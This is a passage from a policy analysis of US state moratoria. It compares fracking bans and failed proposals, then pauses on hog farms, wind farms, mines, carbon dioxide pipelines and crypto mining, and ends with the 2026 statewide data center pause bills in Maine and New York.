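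Opponents are still trying to end New York's ban. *Fracking backers eye reversing New York's 12-year-old ban* (Clukey, 2026) reports that a family that owns the mineral rights under 164 acres in Delaware County sued the state in April 2026, arguing that the ban takes their property without compensation. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, promised to lift the ban.

### Maryland: a moratorium with a deadline

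Maryland's gas is likely in the far west, in Garrett County and part of Allegany County. Companies applied for permits to frack there in 2010 but later withdrew their applications. In 2011 Governor Martin O'Malley, a Democrat, ordered the study that eventually found the risks manageable. His administration proposed drilling rules in January 2015, just before he left office, and the state then withdrew them.

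The legislature passed a moratorium that spring. It barred fracking permits until October 1, 2017, and required the environment department to write new rules in the meantime. The new governor, Larry Hogan, a Republican, let the bill become law without signing it.

The end date meant that legislators had to return to the subject or let the ban on permits expire. Even if it expired, the department would probably not have issued permits until its new rules were final, and a legislative committee had put those rules on hold in December 2016. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Hogan had proposed strict regulation, while Mike Miller, the Democratic president of the senate, suggested a longer moratorium and a nonbinding referendum.

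Campaigners in Maryland wanted a permanent ban. Sierra Club's *Maryland bans fracking* reports that they had five organizers working during the legislative session, delivered 35,000 petitions and letters, and generated more than 5,500 calls to senate offices. Police arrested thirteen protesters. The figures come from the campaigners and show effort more than effect, but the House did pass the ban by 97 to 40.

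Hogan endorsed the ban on March 17, between the House vote and the final Senate vote. He said he no longer believed regulation could make fracking safe, according to DeSmog's *Maryland Passes Ban Bill, Will Become Third State to Block Fracking* (2017). The Senate then passed the ban. Press reports give the vote as 35 to 10, while the bill history on Plural's *HB 1325* (2017) gives it as 36 to 10.

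It is hard to tell how much Hogan's change of mind mattered. Maryland needs three-fifths of each chamber to override a veto, and the House had already passed the bill with 12 votes more than that. The outcome in the Senate was less certain, because its president had favored a different plan. Hogan's support removed the threat of a veto and made it easier for other Republicans to vote yes.

Maryland became the first state with known gas reserves to ban fracking through its legislature when Governor Hogan signed the bill in April 2017, according to AP's *Maryland Governor Signs Fracking Ban into Law* (2017). The Hill's *Maryland governor signs fracking ban into law* reported that the industry called the vote "politically motivated," but the industry had no wells for the ban to close and no permit applications pending.

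### Bans in states with little to drill

Vermont became the first state to ban fracking by statute when Governor Peter Shumlin, a Democrat, signed the bill in May 2012. The state had no known gas reserves, so the ban was a precaution and a political statement, and no landowner or union stood to lose income from it.

New Jersey had little prospect of shale drilling either. Its legislature passed a permanent ban in 2011 by large bipartisan majorities. Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, issued a conditional veto, returning the bill with changes that would become law if the legislature agreed. He replaced the ban with a one-year moratorium, saying that federal studies were still under way. Legislators accepted the change, though environmental groups had wanted the permanent ban, and the moratorium expired in January 2013.

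Washington banned fracking in 2019, under Governor Jay Inslee, a Democrat. Companies had drilled about 600 exploratory wells there since 1900 but never started large-scale production, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* (2019). The votes were still fairly close, at 61 to 37 in the House and 30 to 19 in the Senate. LegiScan's *WA SB5145* (2019) lists only Democrats as sponsors.

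Oregon took three attempts to pass a much weaker law. A 2015 bill began as a ten-year moratorium, but an amendment replaced the moratorium with a study and some permit conditions. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the industry had told legislators existing rules made a moratorium unnecessary. The Statesman Journal reported that the House passed a later bill for a ten-year ban, but that bill did not become law.

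In 2019, when Democrat Kate Brown was governor, the Oregon House again passed a ten-year moratorium on fracking, and a senate committee cut it to five years. *HB 2623 A Staff Measure Summary* (Patrino, 2019) lists whether companies were likely to frack in Oregon at all among the issues the committee discussed. Health and safety groups joined environmental organizations in supporting the bill (Public News Service, 2019).

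Oregon's law exempted gas storage wells, geothermal wells and existing coalbed methane wells, which removed several possible sources of opposition. The moratorium expired on January 2, 2025, and no longer appears in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Oregon Revised Statute Chapter 520* (2025).

### Where proposals failed

Pennsylvania is the closest comparison with New York because the two states share the Marcellus Shale. Companies began drilling it in Pennsylvania in the mid-2000s and had drilled more than 2,000 wells there by the end of 2010. Landowners were collecting royalties, and construction unions had members working on wells and pipelines. From 2012, a state fee on wells brought in roughly $200 million in a typical year, much of it for local governments.

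Bills for a moratorium in Pennsylvania died in committee under governors of both parties. Governor Ed Rendell, a Democrat, stopped new gas leases in state forests in 2010, but companies could still lease private land. The state's Democratic committee called for a moratorium in 2013, as did the Pennsylvania Medical Society in 2016, but neither call changed the law.

Part of Pennsylvania did get a ban. The Delaware River Basin Commission, run by four states and the federal government, put fracking in its basin on hold in 2010 and banned it in 2021. Pennsylvania's representative voted for the ban under Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat who allowed fracking elsewhere in the state. The ban was still in force in July 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Republicans Caved, Didn't Offer Amendment Overturning DRBC Frack Ban* (2026). That post, on a pro-drilling site, called the ban an illegal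 loss of landowners' property rights.

Pennsylvania ended up with opposite policies on the same shale. In most of the state, companies were producing gas before anyone seriously proposed a halt, while in the Delaware basin the Delaware River Basin Commission imposed one before production started. Timing was not the only difference, because the basin also supplies drinking water to Philadelphia and much of New York City.

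California's oil industry was more than a century old when the legislature began to debate fracking. In 2013 the state Assembly rejected a moratorium bill by 37 votes to 24, and Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat, signed a law to regulate fracking instead. Another moratorium bill failed in the state Senate in 2014. Environmental and public health groups supported the bills, while oil companies opposed them.

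In 2021 a California bill covering fracking and several more common ways of extracting oil, such as injecting steam, drew opposition from the state's construction unions and failed in its first committee by one vote. Ten days later Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, told the state's oil regulator to stop issuing fracking permits by 2024. The regulator soon began denying applications, and a formal rule took effect in October 2024. As in New York in 2010, the governor took a narrower step after a broad bill had failed.

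Colorado's Proposition 112 would have been a de facto moratorium on new wells across most of the state's non-federal land. It would have required new wells to be at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools, streams and other sites, which the state's regulator estimated would rule them out on about 85 percent of that land. Environmental and community groups supported the measure. The Colorado Farm Bureau, Democratic Governor John Hickenlooper and both major candidates to succeed him opposed it.

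Opponents, financed mainly by oil and gas companies, spent more than $30 million, while supporters spent less than $2 million. In November 2018, about 55 percent of voters rejected the measure. It still did much better than California's Proposition 15 did in 1976 against a similar campaign. In 2019, Colorado legislators passed a milder law requiring the regulator to put health and safety first, and the regulator later adopted a minimum distance of 2,000 feet, with exceptions.

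Two other states refused to halt fracking even though they had no shale industry to protect. In Florida, bills to ban fracking won committee votes with Republican support from 2017 onward, but none became law. In 2019, Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, ordered the state's environment agency to oppose fracking, but no statute backed the order.

In North Carolina, older drilling laws had effectively prohibited fracking. The legislature voted to legalize it in 2012, and Governor Bev Perdue, a Democrat, vetoed the bill. The House overrode her veto 72 to 47, with exactly the votes it needed. One Democrat who opposed fracking had voted for the override by pressing the wrong button, and House rules did not let her change her vote because it decided the result. But no company went on to frack a well in the state.

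### Did states ban fracking only where they had little to lose?

| State | Outcome | Oil or gas worth drilling? | Modern fracking under way? | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Ban, 2012 | None known | No | Democrat |
| New Jersey | One-year moratorium, 2012 | Little | No | Republican |
| New York | Permits held from 2008; ban, 2014–15; statute, 2020 | Yes, amount uncertain | No | Democrats |
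| Maryland | Moratorium, 2015; ban, 2017 | Yes, mainly in two counties | No | Republican |
| Washington | Ban, 2019 | None proven | No | Democrat |
| Oregon | Moratorium, 2019–2025 | Little | No | Democrat |
| Florida | Bills failed | Little | No | Republicans |
| North Carolina | Prohibition lifted, 2012 | Little | No | Democrat |
| Pennsylvania | Bills failed | Yes | Yes | Both parties |
| Colorado | Ballot measure failed, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Democrat |
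| California | Bills failed; regulator ended permits, 2021–24 | Yes, mostly oil | Yes | Democrats |

Whether modern fracking had already started in a state predicts a halt better than the amount of gas underground. Legislatures imposed a halt in six of the eight states in the table that had no working industry, while neither legislators nor voters did so in the three that had one. The amount of gas is a poor predictor on its own, because New York and Maryland both stopped fracking despite having enough to attract companies. Eleven states are too few for precise estimates. Six out of eight also overstates how often states without an industry act, because many of them never seriously considered a ban and are not in the table.

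New York arguably had a lot to lose from stopping fracking in 2008, but much less by 2014. Gas prices had fallen by 62 percent since the halt began, to $3.70 per million British thermal units, according to Transport Topics. That comparison starts near the price peak of 2008, so it exaggerates the long-term decline. The state and many towns had also planned restrictions that would have closed much of the shale to drilling. State officials cited doubtful economic benefits as well as health when they announced the ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New York bans fracking*.

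The people with the most to gain were also a small share of each state's voters. The five counties that Cuomo considered opening had about 490,000 residents in 2010, or 2.5 percent of New York's population. Garrett and Allegany counties have less than 2 percent of Maryland's. A ban could cost a landowner with a lease a life-changing sum. Cuomo said people in the affected communities had told him, "I have no alternative but fracking," according to Kaplan (2014), in *Citing Health Risks, Cuomo Bans Fracking in New York State*. Most other voters gave up only a share of future tax revenue and perhaps slightly cheaper gas, and many of them worried about their drinking water.

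The positions of interest groups explain less, because they were similar in states that reached opposite results. Environmental groups supported halts almost everywhere, as did doctors and public health advocates in New York, Maryland and Pennsylvania. Landowners who hoped for royalties opposed halts, while some neighbors and tourism businesses supported them. Construction unions tended to favor drilling where it promised jobs. In Pennsylvania, opponents of a halt already had wells, wages and royalties to protect.

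New York lacked a fracking industry partly because of the halt itself. Its regulator had held up permits since 2008, so the state had no high-volume shale wells in 2014. If the regulator had finished its review in 2010, companies might have drilled hundreds of wells before Cuomo decided, and he would have faced a situation more like Pennsylvania's. The early delay probably did more to make a ban possible than the vetoed bill or the executive order that replaced it.

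A state can end fracking after it has started, as California did, but conditions there were favorable. Oil production had been falling for decades, and the state estimated that only about 2 percent of it came from fracking. Governor Newsom's order did not restrict other extraction methods, and he could issue it without votes from legislators whose districts depended on oil.

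## What happened when states paused hog farms, wind farms, mines, pipelines and crypto mining?

Most states that stopped fracking had no working industry to lose, and environmental groups led the campaigns. Seven smaller moratoria on other kinds of facility, passed between 1982 and 2024, did not all fit this pattern. North Carolina stopped new hog farms when it already had one of the largest hog industries in the country. Two of the seven blocked wind farms, and a Republican legislature passed one of those although clean energy groups opposed it.

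| State and facility | Enacted | When permits could resume | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, uranium mines | 1982 | July 1983; from 1983, once the legislature created a permit program | Democrats |
| North Carolina, hog farms | August 1997 | March 1999, later extended | Split legislature, Democratic governor |
| Wisconsin, sulfide mines | April 1998 | After proof that similar mines had not polluted | Split legislature, Republican governor |
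| Connecticut, wind farms | 2011 | Once the state adopted siting rules | Democrats |
| North Carolina, wind farms | July 2017 | After December 31, 2018 | Republican legislature, Democratic governor |
| New York, fossil-fueled crypto mines | November 2022 | November 2024 | Democrats |
| Illinois, carbon dioxide pipelines | July 2024 | After new federal safety rules, or July 1, 2026 | Democrats |

### North Carolina's hog farms

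In the mid-1990s, North Carolina raised more hogs than any state except Iowa. Its large farms flushed manure into open pits called lagoons and sprayed the liquid on fields. In June 1995, a lagoon burst and spilled about 25 million gallons of waste, much of which reached the New River.

Two years later the legislature passed a moratorium as part of a broad water quality law, which Governor Jim Hunt, a Democrat, signed on August 27, 1997, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. Republicans controlled the state House and Democrats the Senate. WRAL's *New Year Means New Laws* reported that both parties called the law a landmark.

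North Carolina's *Clean Water Responsibility and Environmentally Sound Policy Act* (1997) barred new or expanded farms with 250 or more hogs from March 1, 1997, to March 1, 1999. The start date was almost six months before Governor Hunt signed the law, which reduced the advantage of rushing to build while legislators debated. The stated purposes were to give counties time to write zoning rules and researchers time to finish studies the legislature had already ordered.

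The law had seven exceptions. Farmers could make repairs, and they could go ahead with a new farm if they already had a permit, or if they had laid a foundation, signed a building contract or started spending a construction loan before March 1. They could also build at any time if they used an approved waste system without a lagoon. So the moratorium targeted one method of handling waste more than hog farming itself.

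None of those exceptions applied in inland counties that had fewer than 75,000 people and more than $150 million a year in tourism spending. Legislators probably had in mind Moore County, home of the Pinehurst golf resort, where the moratorium protected tourism from hog farming.

Supporting the restrictions could be politically risky. Cindy Watson, a Republican who represented part of the hog-farming region, backed them and lost her 1998 primary after a group of hog producers ran advertisements against her.

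The fracking cases suggested that a working industry usually prevents a halt, but the hog industry did not prevent this one. The reason may be that existing hog farms depend less on new construction than gas companies do. Output from a shale well falls steeply in its first few years, so a gas company has to keep drilling to maintain production, while a hog farm can run for decades. The moratorium stopped the industry from growing but did not cut existing farmers' income, much as most of the nuclear laws let existing reactors keep running.

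The legislature extended the moratorium several times. By April 2001 an extension was uncontroversial, and the complaints came from environmentalists. Environmental Defense Fund's *N.C. Environmental Defense Calls Hog Farm Bill Hollow* (2001) supported an extension but argued that pork companies would never replace their lagoons if lawmakers did nothing else. In 2007 the legislature replaced the moratorium with permanent standards that new lagoons could not meet. *What's That Smell?* (2025), a legal history of the lagoons, covers both the moratorium and the 2007 law.

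Mississippi followed North Carolina within a year. On April 13, 1998, its governor signed a moratorium, also with exceptions, on permits for large new hog operations, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Regulating Large Scale Feedlots*.

### Wind farms in Connecticut and North Carolina

Connecticut's moratorium began with a dispute over two proposed wind projects, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut's Moratorium On Wind Projects To End?* (2014). One was in Prospect, whose Democratic representative, Vickie Nardello, co-chaired the legislature's energy committee. The state had no specific rules on how far a turbine should stand from a house.

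Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 11-245* (2011) required the Connecticut Siting Council, the state body that approves power facilities, to adopt rules for wind turbines by July 1, 2012. The rules had to cover distance from neighbors, noise, flickering shadows from the blades and the risk of ice flying off them. The council could not act on any application for a wind turbine until the rules were in place, according to the statute reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 16-50kk*. The act never used the word "moratorium", but the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2020) concluded that it had effectively created one.

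The act set a deadline for the rules but no end date for the moratorium. A committee of legislators had to approve the rules, and it kept rejecting the council's drafts, according to Hartford Business Journal's *CT banned wind turbines since 2011*. The committee approved them on April 22, 2014, almost 22 months late (Day Pitney, *Connecticut Lawmakers Approve Wind Regulations*, 2014). A small group of legislators could therefore prolong the moratorium without passing another law.

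In March 2017, six Republican legislators in North Carolina sponsored a bill to halt permits for wind farms while the state studied how turbines affected military training. The bill died in a committee on military affairs, according to LegiScan's *Military Operations Protection Act of 2017* (2017).

Three months later the same idea became law in a different bill. House Bill 589 was a package of solar energy reforms that industry and environmental groups had negotiated over nine months. Near the end of the session Harry Brown, the Republican majority leader in the state Senate, added a halt on wind permits. Brown represented Onslow County, home of the Marine Corps base Camp Lejeune, and said a consultant needed time to map possible conflicts with training flights.

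The military had not asked for the delay over any particular project. Officials who had to approve each wind farm said no pending project in the state would interfere with training, WRAL TechWire reported. The wind industry pointed out that the Defense Department could already review and block wind farms, according to Daily Energy Insider's *North Carolina legislature advances moratorium on new wind farm permits through 2018*. The moratorium could affect two planned projects, in Chowan and Tyrrell counties (Smart Energy Decisions' *N.C. legislators attempt to halt wind farm permits* (2017)).

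Governor Roy Cooper, a Democrat, signed the bill on July 27 even though he objected to its "ugly, last-minute, politically motivated wind moratorium." Agri-Pulse's *New North Carolina law expands solar, restricts wind* reported that he said a successful veto would destroy the solar agreement. When he signed it, he also ordered state agencies to prepare wind projects for quick approval once the moratorium ended. The legislature went ahead with a $150,000 study of the military question. Radford's *NC General Assembly Issues RFP As Part of 18-Month Wind Energy Moratorium* (2017) called the study unnecessary.

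The two North Carolina bills had the same stated purpose and similar supporters in the same session. Brown's version succeeded because opponents could not reject it without losing something else they wanted. A count of standalone moratorium bills would include only the one that failed.

The two wind moratoria show that these laws do not always come from environmentalists trying to stop polluting industries. Wind farms emit no carbon dioxide when they run. Connecticut's legislators responded to people who did not want turbines near their homes, though some of those concerns, such as noise and harm to wildlife, were environmental in a local sense. In North Carolina, the stated reason was national defense, and environmental groups opposed the moratorium.

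### Mining in Virginia and Wisconsin

Around 1980 a company found a large uranium deposit at Coles Hill, in southern Virginia. In 1982 the legislature allowed exploration but told state agencies not to accept applications for uranium mining before July 1, 1983. The next year it moved the date to 1984 and also extended the halt until it passed a law setting up a permit program, which it has never done.

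That condition turned a one-year pause into an indefinite ban. Anyone who wanted a mine now needed a new law, and opponents only had to block it. In 2013 John Watkins, a Republican state senator, sponsored a bill to create a permit program but withdrew it when he could not find enough votes in committee. Opponents included Republicans from the area around the deposit and the city of Virginia Beach, which takes drinking water from a lake downstream. In 2019 the US Supreme Court let the ban stand.

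Wisconsin passed its law in response to a plan for a zinc and copper mine near Crandon, close to the Wolf River and the Mole Lake Ojibwe reservation. Zinc and copper often occur in sulfide ore, which can produce acid when exposed to air and water. The acid can carry metals into rivers and wells.

The 1998 law let the state approve a sulfide mine only if the applicant could point to one similar mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for at least ten years without polluting water. Supporters called it the "prove it first" law. Like the nuclear waste conditions, it put the burden of proof on the industry and set no date for any approval.

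Spencer Black, a Democrat, led the effort in the state Assembly, and Tommy Thompson, a Republican governor, signed the bill. Tribes, environmentalists and people who fished the Wolf River supported it, while mining companies opposed it. Republicans repealed the law in 2017 under Governor Scott Walker, long after the plan for the Crandon mine had ended.

### Carbon dioxide pipelines in Illinois

Carbon capture means collecting carbon dioxide from a factory or power plant and pumping it underground to keep it from warming the climate. The gas usually travels by pipeline. In 2020, a carbon dioxide pipeline ruptured near Satartia, Mississippi, and sent dozens of people to the hospital. Companies soon proposed pipelines across Illinois to serve ethanol plants, and landowners and environmental groups opposed the projects.

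The Illinois legislature passed a pause on carbon dioxide pipelines in May 2024 as part of a larger law on carbon capture. The vote was 78 to 29 in the House and 43 to 12 in the Senate, according to NPR Illinois (2024). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 18. The law barred the state's utility regulator from approving a pipeline until federal regulators revised their safety rules or until July 1, 2026, whichever came first (Quarles' *The Illinois SAFE CCS Act provides a regulatory foundation for Carbon Capture*).

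If there were still no new federal rules by the later date, the regulator could again approve pipelines, but with the added condition that the company first obtain all its other approvals, according to the summary of a later bill in Open States' *SB 1697* (2025).

Both sides got something from the agreement. Earthjustice's *We Passed a Law in Illinois to Protect Communities from CCS* describes how environmental negotiators obtained the pause, limits on air pollution and detailed modeling of pipeline ruptures. The industry got a legal framework for capturing and storing carbon. The Capture Jobs Now Coalition, which supported carbon capture, welcomed the law, according to Sun Times News' *Capture Jobs Now Coalition applauds approval of SAFE CCS Act*. A pause of at most two years was probably acceptable to companies whose projects would take years to plan anyway.

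Illinois was the second state to pause carbon dioxide pipelines, after California, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Landmark Carbon Capture Bill*. The pause again targeted a technology meant to reduce emissions, though this time many environmentalists doubted that it would.

### New York's first attempt to pause crypto mining

New York's 2022 law is the closest of these precedents to a data center moratorium, because it restricted buildings full of computers over their energy use. Bitcoin and some other digital currencies rely on proof of work, in which computers compete to solve puzzles and the winner earns new coins. The puzzles get harder as more computers join, so the competition uses a lot of electricity.

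The dispute began at the Greenidge power plant on Seneca Lake, in the Finger Lakes region. An investment firm bought the disused coal plant in 2014, converted it to natural gas and later installed Bitcoin mining computers. In April 2021 Greenidge received permission to expand and planned to use more than 80 of the plant's 106 megawatts for mining, according to WSKG's *NY Senate Passes Crypto Moratorium, Assembly Prospects Remain Unclear*. The electricity goes straight to the computers without passing through the public grid, an arrangement known as behind-the-meter power.

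Anna Kelles, a first-term Democrat from nearby Ithaca, introduced a moratorium bill in the state Assembly in May 2021. She first proposed a three-year halt on energy-intensive mining (Mantius 2021, *Crypto mining moratorium bill targets big energy users*). The version that reached the state Senate in June would have barred permits for proof-of-work operations in general. The Senate passed it 36 to 27, with one Republican in favor and eight Democrats against.

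The bill then failed because the Assembly did not vote on it before the session ended. Unions had opposed it, led by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which said it supported the state's climate goals but objected to banning a business because of its technology and power source. Kelles replied that digital currencies had at least 15 other ways to check transactions, all using far less energy.

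### The narrower bill that passed

Kelles returned in 2022 with a bill for a two-year pause that covered only crypto mines with their own fossil-fueled power. "This is a power plant bill," she said. The Assembly passed it 91 to 56 on April 26, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2022). All 50 of its sponsors were Democrats.

The bill then stalled in the Senate's environment committee. The chair, Todd Kaminsky, also a Democrat, had said that ending crypto mining in New York would be "a catastrophe." Around noon on June 2 the bill still seemed to have failed, but Kevin Parker, its main sponsor in the Senate, got it to the floor, and it passed 35 to 28 early on June 3. *Crypto moratorium approved after surprising early-morning NYS Senate vote* (Mantius, 2022) quotes an opponent of the Greenidge plant who said the industry had spent $1.2 million lobbying against the bill.

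Unions were divided over the bill. The electrical workers still opposed it (New York Focus, *Electrical Workers Union Fights to Expand Fossil Fuel-Powered Crypto Mining*, 2022), while the health care workers' union 1199SEIU joined the Sierra Club and other environmental groups in supporting it (Parker, *Senator Parker and Assemblymember Kelles Push To Address Fossil Fuel Burning Power*, 2022). The head of a crypto trade group wanted a state task force to study the industry before any restrictions, whereas the moratorium's supporters wanted the state to issue no new permits while it studied the industry.

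Neither chamber had passed the bill by a veto-proof margin, so it depended on Governor Hochul. She signed it on November 22, 172 days after the Senate's vote. She could wait that long because New York's deadline for a governor to act starts only when the legislature formally delivers a bill, and Open States' *A 7389* (2021) shows that the legislature delivered this one the day she signed it.

By then Hochul had won the November election, and the crypto exchange FTX had collapsed. Beattie (2022) suggested in *New York becomes first state to ban crypto mining* that the collapse gave her some political cover. Hochul said she had signed the bill to support the state's climate law and would continue to promote jobs upstate. The Empire Center, a think tank that opposed the law, complained in *Hochul's Call on Crypto Bill Puts Climate Agenda over Upstate Economy* that she had kept her position from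 voters. The delay looks like a way to avoid upsetting either unions or environmentalists before the election, but there is no direct evidence of her motive.

### Who the crypto law covered

For two years the state could not issue new air permits, or renew old ones, for power plants that burned fossil fuels to run proof-of-work mining on site. The law did not cover mines that bought electricity from the grid, however large, or ran on renewable or nuclear power, so Coinmint's mine at Massena, one of the largest in the world, could keep operating.

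Greenidge's plant, which had prompted the bill, was also exempt, as was a similar one in North Tonawanda. The law applied only to applications filed after it took effect, and Greenidge had applied to renew its permit in March 2021, as the company pointed out in WENY's *New York to Become First State in the Nation to Limit Cryptocurrency*.

Other companies could still have copied Greenidge by turning some of New York's several dozen disused power plants into crypto mines. But the price of Bitcoin had fallen so far by late 2022 that new conversions were very unlikely even without a moratorium, according to *New York's cryptomining law spotlights industry's massive energy use, greenhouse gas emissions* (2022). As with the later nuclear laws, the state gave up little by passing the moratorium.

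In June 2022 the state's environmental regulator, the DEC, refused to renew Greenidge's air permits because its plant did not comply with a different law, New York's 2019 climate act (WSKG's *Environmental regulator denies Greenidge Generation's air permits over cryptocurrency mining* (2022)). The plant kept running while Greenidge contested the decision, and in November 2025 the DEC approved a permit after the company agreed to cut emissions. Sierra Club's *DEC APPROVES SENECA LAKE BITCOIN MINING PERMIT, HOCHUL'S ENVIRONMENTAL BACKSLIDING DETAILED* (2025) criticized the approval.

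### The study that came too late

The crypto law required the DEC to study the industry's energy use, emissions and effects on water within one year, by November 22, 2023. That would have left legislators another year to decide what to do before the moratorium ended.

The DEC missed the deadline by a wide margin. It was still taking comments on what the study should cover in February 2024, and it settled the scope that April (New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (2024)). A month before the moratorium was due to expire, Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that there was still no study. The moratorium ended on November 22, 2024, and the DEC published a draft of the study in May 2025.

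The draft identified 11 crypto mining operations in the state and estimated that they emit three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That estimate is closer to an upper limit for those 11 sites than to a measurement. Companies do not have to report their electricity use, and Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) explains that the DEC assumed every site used proof of work and ran at full capacity. The draft's policy options ranged from requiring companies to disclose their energy sources to banning proof-of-work mining.

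Environmental groups were still urging the DEC to finish the study in October 2025 (Reinvent Albany, 2025), and the state does not appear to have published a final version since.

In February 2025, one legislator introduced a bill to revive the moratorium and continue it until a year after the study was complete. The bill had no other sponsors and never got a vote, and it died on July 16 when the Assembly struck its enacting clause (Open States' *A 5353* (2025)). Because the original law had a fixed end date, the DEC's delay helped the industry. If the law had instead tied the end date to the study's completion, the delay would have prolonged the moratorium, as delay did in Connecticut.

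Greenidge has since moved on from Bitcoin. Misdary (2026) reported in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* that the company renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power in July 2026 and announced plans to turn the Seneca Lake site into an AI data center. It asked for another 200 megawatts from the grid, almost twice the site's existing capacity of 107 megawatts.

Even if the 2022 law were still in force, it would not have stopped a crypto mine from switching its computers to other work, because it applied only to proof-of-work mining. Hochul's 2026 order on data centers covers facilities based on their electricity use, and it applies to expansions as well as new construction. It is unclear whether the order also applies to a crypto mine that makes this switch. The DEC would not say, and it had not yet received an application for the change.

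## Why did most statewide data center pauses fail in 2026?

In the 2025–26 sessions, legislators in 16 states introduced bills to halt new data centers statewide. Only the bills in Maine and New York passed both chambers. Maine's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor had neither signed nor vetoed the other by December 2, 2026. Two states, New York and Texas, paused data centers that year, both by order of the governor.

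### Which states had a bill

Published counts differ, and even lists of the same length name different states. The Rockefeller Institute and ION Analytics each list 14 states, but ION Analytics includes North Carolina and Missouri instead of Virginia and Pennsylvania.

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 14 states on June 2, according to the Washington Examiner, and later 15, according to North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). The memo names only 14 of the 15, including Delaware, which the Rockefeller Institute leaves out. The unnamed state is probably Michigan.

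The table below combines these lists and covers 15 states plus North Carolina. It leaves out Missouri and Kansas, whose bills covered only part of each state. Missouri's applied to St. Louis, and Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026) describes the Kansas bill as aimed at counties short of water. The surveys that name Delaware and North Carolina don't give the size or length of the pauses proposed there.

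| State and bill | Minimum size | Proposed length | Control of legislature | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | — | — | Democrats | Introduced |
| Georgia (HB 1059) | None | Until December 2028 | Republicans | Died without a floor vote |
| Maine (LD 307) | 20 MW | Until November 2027 | Democrats | Passed; vetoed; override failed |
| Maryland (HB 120) | None | Until a further law passes | Democrats | Died without a floor vote |
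| Michigan (HB 5594) | None | Until April 2027 | Split | In committee in June |
| Minnesota (HF 4888) | 100 MW | Until a state report, and at least July 2027 | Split | Died without a floor vote |
| New Hampshire (HB 1265) | None | One year | Republicans | Died without a floor vote |
| New York (A 11560) | 20 MW | One year | Democrats | Passed; awaiting governor |
| North Carolina (HB 1189) | — | — | Republicans | In committee in June |
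| Oklahoma (SB 1488) | 100 MW | Until November 2029 | Republicans | Died without a floor vote |
| Pennsylvania (HB 2533) | 25 MW | Three years | Split | Introduced |
| South Carolina (H 5526) | 5 MW | Until the legislature adopts a framework | Republicans | Introduced |
| South Dakota (SB 232) | 50 MW | Until June 2027 | Republicans | Died without a floor vote |
| Vermont (S 205) | 100 MW | Until July 2030 | Democrats | Introduced |
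| Virginia (HB 1515) | 1 MW | Until July 2028, or until the state clears its queue of grid requests | Democrats | Failed to advance |
| Wisconsin (SB 1061) | 100 MW | Until certain conditions are met | Republicans | Died without a floor vote |

Vermont is the hardest state to classify. The table uses S 205 because it would have stopped construction. ION Analytics counts a different bill, H.727, as a moratorium that passed but was vetoed. But Conservation Law Foundation's *Vermont Legislature Passes One of the Nation's Strongest Data Center Laws* (2026) describes H.727 as a set of rules for building and running large data centers.

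Members of both parties sponsored moratorium bills, as MultiState noted in the spring. Oklahoma's sponsor, Kendal Sacchieri, was a Republican. Ruwa Romman, a Democrat, sponsored a second, shorter Georgia moratorium that was to end in March 2027 (Carrier Management, 2026). But the only two bills that passed were in states where Democrats held both chambers and the governor's office. Bills stalled in Maryland, Virginia and Delaware even though Democrats controlled those states too.

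The pauses in the two bills that passed were also fairly short. Maine's would have lasted about a year and a half and New York's one year, while legislators in Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Vermont proposed three years or more. However, New Hampshire's bill failed even though its pause would have lasted only one year.

### Maine's bill and the mill in Jay

Maine's legislature passed LD 307 on April 14, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate. The bill would have frozen permits and created a 13-member council to study where data centers should go and report by February 1, 2027. The freeze would have continued for nine months after the report, giving legislators time to act on it.

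Maine's bill failed because of a dispute over one site. A developer planned a $550 million data center in the town of Jay, in the buildings of a paper mill that had closed in 2023. Legislators rejected an exemption for the project. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat from the same county, vetoed the bill on April 24 and said she would have signed it with the exemption.

Her veto message, published by the Maine Governor's Office, said the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. It would also reuse the mill's water and electrical equipment, so she expected it to avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all asked her to protect it.

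Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, disputed most of this during the override debate, as Budion reported. She said some of the project's permits were for an earlier plan for the site and that the developer had given her committee no proof of its claims about water and power. Mills wrote that the town had worked on the data center for two years, but Sachs said town officials had learned of it only after she introduced her bill.

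The 100 permanent jobs promised were far more than usual for a data center. *Data Centers*, a National Conference of State Legislatures presentation, puts the typical number at about 10 to 20 (McWard, 2026). Still, even a modest number of jobs matters to a town that has lost its main employer, and Jay would have received the property tax regardless of how many jobs were created.

The House failed to override the veto on April 29, voting 72 to 65 in favor, 20 votes short of two-thirds. Supporters had lost only seven votes since passage, but their original 79 would not have been enough either. The bill had therefore depended on Mills not vetoing it, and refusing the exemption gave her a reason to veto it. New York's crypto mining law, by contrast, spared the power plant that had prompted it.

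Mills might have found another objection. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce had asked her to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. But she had said in writing that she would sign a version with the exemption, and going back on that would have been awkward. On the day of the override vote, she created a 15-member advisory council much like the one in the bill, with recommendations due in January 2027. Her order did not pause any projects in the meantime.

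### New York's bill and Executive Order 62

New York's bill was much stronger when Democratic legislators introduced it in February 2026. It would have frozen state and local approvals for three years (French, 2026, *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*). By June, they had shortened the freeze to one year and limited it to permits from the state's environmental regulator, the DEC.

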